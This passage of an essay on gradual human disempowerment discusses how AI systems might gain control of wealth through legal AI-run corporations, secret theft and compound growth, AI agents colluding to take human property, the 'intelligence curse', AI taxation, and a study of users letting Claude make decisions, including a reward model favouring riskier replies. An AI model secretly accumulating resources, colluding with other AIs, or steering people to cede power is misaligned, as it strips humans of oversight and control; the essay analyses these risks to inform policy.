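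This is a strong argument against relying on ownership and market prices alone, but those are the only defences people have in the model. Real owners could compare each machine's software with an approved original, or replace the software in every machine at once, which would wipe out years of accumulated errors. The proof also shows where the process ends but not how long it takes, so owners might have plenty of time to notice that they were getting less.

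The second way is through law. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would have to own. It could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Every official action would need a secure digital certificate, so that investigators could trace it to the owners. A court can't usefully fine an AI agent that owns nothing and may have vanished, but it could confiscate an A-corp's money and computing power. An AI that needed those for its goals would have a reason to obey the law.

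Humans would own the A-corps, so the proposal doesn't by itself give AI systems wealth of their own. But Arbel and colleagues note in a footnote that an owner might reasonably let a successful AI spend some of the company's assets on the AI's own goals, as a kind of salary. If A-corps held half the world's wealth and let their AI managers keep 2% of that half, AI systems would start with 1% of the world's wealth, as in the middle row of the table above.

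Arbel and colleagues answer this worry by saying that governments could tax A-corps, and that voters could ban them from critical sectors or limit the size of those without a good record. This answer relies on votes to protect property, which Kulveit calls a shell game. Their stronger argument is that AI agents that seek resources but can't legally own them may acquire them in ways that nobody can see or tax. Mowshowitz agrees that an economy full of AI agents would work badly if they couldn't own anything, but thinks they would end up with all the capital if they could. AI agents might also agree among themselves to respect each other's property and take ours.

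Theft looks like the slowest way for AI systems to gain control of wealth, unless they are strong enough to take whatever they want, which would be a deliberate takeover. If an AI secretly stole $1 billion and its wealth grew 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it would need 131 years to control half of the world's household wealth, which is roughly $500 trillion. With a gap of 30 points, it would need 44 years. It would have to stay hidden for much of that time.

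### Whether states would still need their citizens

Kulveit pointed out in reply to Davidson that property rights depend on the state enforcing them, and added that even more would depend on the state if people lived on investments and benefits. Davidson answered that everything depends on the state already. That is true, but people who can work can earn more if they lose their savings, while a pensioner who loses their pension may go hungry.

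The "intelligence curse" is the idea that governments would stop investing in people once AI produced most of their revenue. If AI companies paid nearly all the tax, spending on schools and hospitals would bring the government little revenue in return. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poor populations and bad governments.

The evidence from those countries is mixed. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and states that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on health care, schools and public jobs. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources. Oman cut deaths among young children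 from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, the rate was 263 in 1971 and still 109 in 2010.

One explanation for the difference is that rulers share the money when they fear their people. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion and needed to win the population over. A government with an army of obedient machines would have less to fear. And although Omanis live fairly well, they can't vote the sultan out. In Bales's terms, they are disenfranchised without being incapacitated, and if AI paid for everything, people in many countries could end up in the same position.

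Norway is the best counterexample. It was a stable democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it pays its oil revenue into a public fund now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. Rights that are secure before the money arrives can evidently survive it. But Norwegians still do most of their country's work and pay high taxes, so their government has always needed them. Researchers also disagree about how much of the curse is due to oil, since a badly run country may depend on oil because it never developed other industries. We can't tell from these cases whether good institutions would last if the government no longer needed people's work or taxes.

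David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of Kulveit's paper, doubts that votes would be enough. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he argued that democracy spread because countries with educated, free citizens had stronger economies and armies. He expects elections to continue, and voters to keep choosing politicians who promise to keep humans involved. But he also expects those politicians to keep finding that they can't do so without falling behind rival countries that have automated.

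Duvenaud also thinks governments would restrict protest. States can tolerate marches and road blocks partly because most people have to go to work the next morning. If 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, he thinks a state that allowed protest as freely as today's democracies do might collapse. Wiblin countered that people with unlimited free time and AI assistants would be more powerful activists than ever, and Duvenaud answered that this is why governments would crack down. That is plausible for a government with reliable machines to do the policing, but a government that cracked down on a third of the electorate would still have to win the next election, and he didn't explain how it would. He admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small share of the proceeds forever.

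### Taxing AI

Taxes could give people an income from AI whether or not they owned any of it. Governments would have to change what they tax, because at present they rely heavily on wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, derive a limit on what taxes on work can raise:

largest possible labour tax revenue ÷ national income = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly people cut back on taxable work when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46% of national income when capital gets 40% of income, and below 10% when capital gets 90%.

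Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes in a first stage, when AI does the work but people still buy the products. In a second stage, AI systems would use a growing share of resources themselves, so taxes on what people buy would miss most of the economy. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they suggest governments might then want to tax the resources AI systems accumulate. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on that capital is about 4%.

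That rate balances what people consume now against faster growth later. It isn't designed to keep people in control. In the wealth-share calculation, if a government taxes AI-controlled wealth at a rate *t* each year and invests the money for people, the share that AI systems control settles at

long-run AI share = 1 − *t*/*d*

With a gap of 10 points, a 4% tax would leave AI systems with 60% of all wealth, and a 5% tax would hold them to half. If people spent the money instead of investing it, the tax would have to match the whole gap to stop the AI share from growing. A government that could enforce such a tax could prevent AI systems from taking over the economy by compound growth, but ensuring that it still wanted to would be harder.

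Irwin and colleagues propose a tax for the first stage, a surcharge on each token that an AI company bills for. At a 10% rate, $1 of AI use would incur 10 cents in tax. Businesses that used AI to make other things wouldn't pay, so the tax would discourage investment less. The country where the customer lived would collect it, so countries with no AI companies would get some of the money. Cloud computing companies would check the token counts. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that people who run models on their own machines could avoid the tax, and that the countries that host the leading AI companies might block it.

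Any tax on AI also makes the government depend on AI for revenue, and the intelligence curse is about this dependence. Irwin and colleagues therefore want laws in place before governments lose interest in their citizens. Davidson suggests going further by using AI taxes to give everyone a stake, which the law would require them to invest, spending only the income. People would then own property and wouldn't have to win political support for a benefit every year. A hostile government could still confiscate the stakes, but taking property that everyone already has is harder than quietly letting a benefit shrink.

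### If a few people controlled the AI

Davidson thinks that if AI does what its owners want, power is much more likely to pass to a small group of people than to AI. Ownership, the intelligence curse and obedient machines would all help concentrate power, because owners of AI companies would have most of the income and governments would need fewer people's cooperation. Control is also often more concentrated than wealth. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns about 13% of Meta but has around 60% of the votes through special shares. Trammell and Patel expect a similar divide between countries, because poor countries could no longer catch up by using imported equipment to make cheap labour more productive.

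For nearly everyone, this would feel much like an AI takeover, although it wouldn't be one. People disagree about whether it would last. Kulveit thinks presidents and chief executives often serve their institutions more than they control them. If a government's AI systems serve the state in general, he expects people in office to end up approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems instead serve the president personally, he thinks the republic has become a dictatorship, and he expects both officials and citizens to fight that.

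Davidson asks why people in office wouldn't see the first possibility coming and change the systems' instructions. Kulveit has no complete answer, but he doubts that wealth and office protect anyone's judgment. He notes that anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, can influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replies that people who believe bad ideas tend to lose influence, and that humans would own the AI systems that produced the culture.

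A reader of Davidson's essay drew a parallel with eighteenth-century France, where most of the best writers were not great aristocrats. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire although his ideas undermined it, and some nobles came to believe that they should have less power. AI systems that wrote everything the powerful read might likewise persuade them to give up power. But the reader argued that the court put up with Voltaire because nobody on its own side was as witty, whereas AI would make witty writing plentiful. Even if people who wanted humans to stay in charge paid for only 1% of what AI wrote, their 1% might be just as entertaining. This is a fair reason to doubt that AI would persuade the last powerful humans to give up power, unless the AI systems they trusted were all misaligned in the same direction.

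### How far people already hand over decisions

Owners and voters are in control only if they make up their own minds. The best data on whether people let AI decide for them come from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), whose four authors include Duvenaud and two Anthropic researchers. The researchers had AI systems classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort someone's picture of reality, replace their moral judgment, or lead them to act against their own values.

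Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of those on software. In some of the relationship conversations, people repeatedly asked what to text a romantic partner, sent Claude's words almost unchanged, and followed its advice on how many hours to wait. Sharma and colleagues found signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. Some of those people came back to say that the message "wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, because most people who regret following advice don't return to tell the chatbot.

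In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking about 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them. Respondents were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than health or professional ones, and many wanted AI to do most of a task while they kept oversight or the final decision. People who had already used AI for a task were more eager to automate it. If using AI makes people more willing to delegate, the limits they describe today may not hold, but it could equally be that people who like delegating try AI first.

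Surveys like this can be misleading. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that most studies measure what people intend or report, and few observe people relying on AI for an important decision. Experiments suggest that people might not notice their judgment slipping. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who saw an AI's answer became less willing to admit that they didn't know, even though the researchers had chosen questions the AI nearly always got wrong and rewarded participants for accuracy. A study of young adults, *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), found that those who depended on chatbots commonly consulted them about life decisions.

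None of this comes close to society losing control. A person who lets Claude write their love letters can stop at any time, and very few of these conversations involved running a company or a country. The findings about incentives are more worrying. In feedback that users sent to Anthropic between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with at least a moderate risk became more common, though the cause is unclear and the kind of people who sent feedback may have changed. Users also gave those conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. When Sharma and colleagues tested a model that scores chatbot replies for use in training, it sometimes gave the riskier reply the higher score, even though its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.
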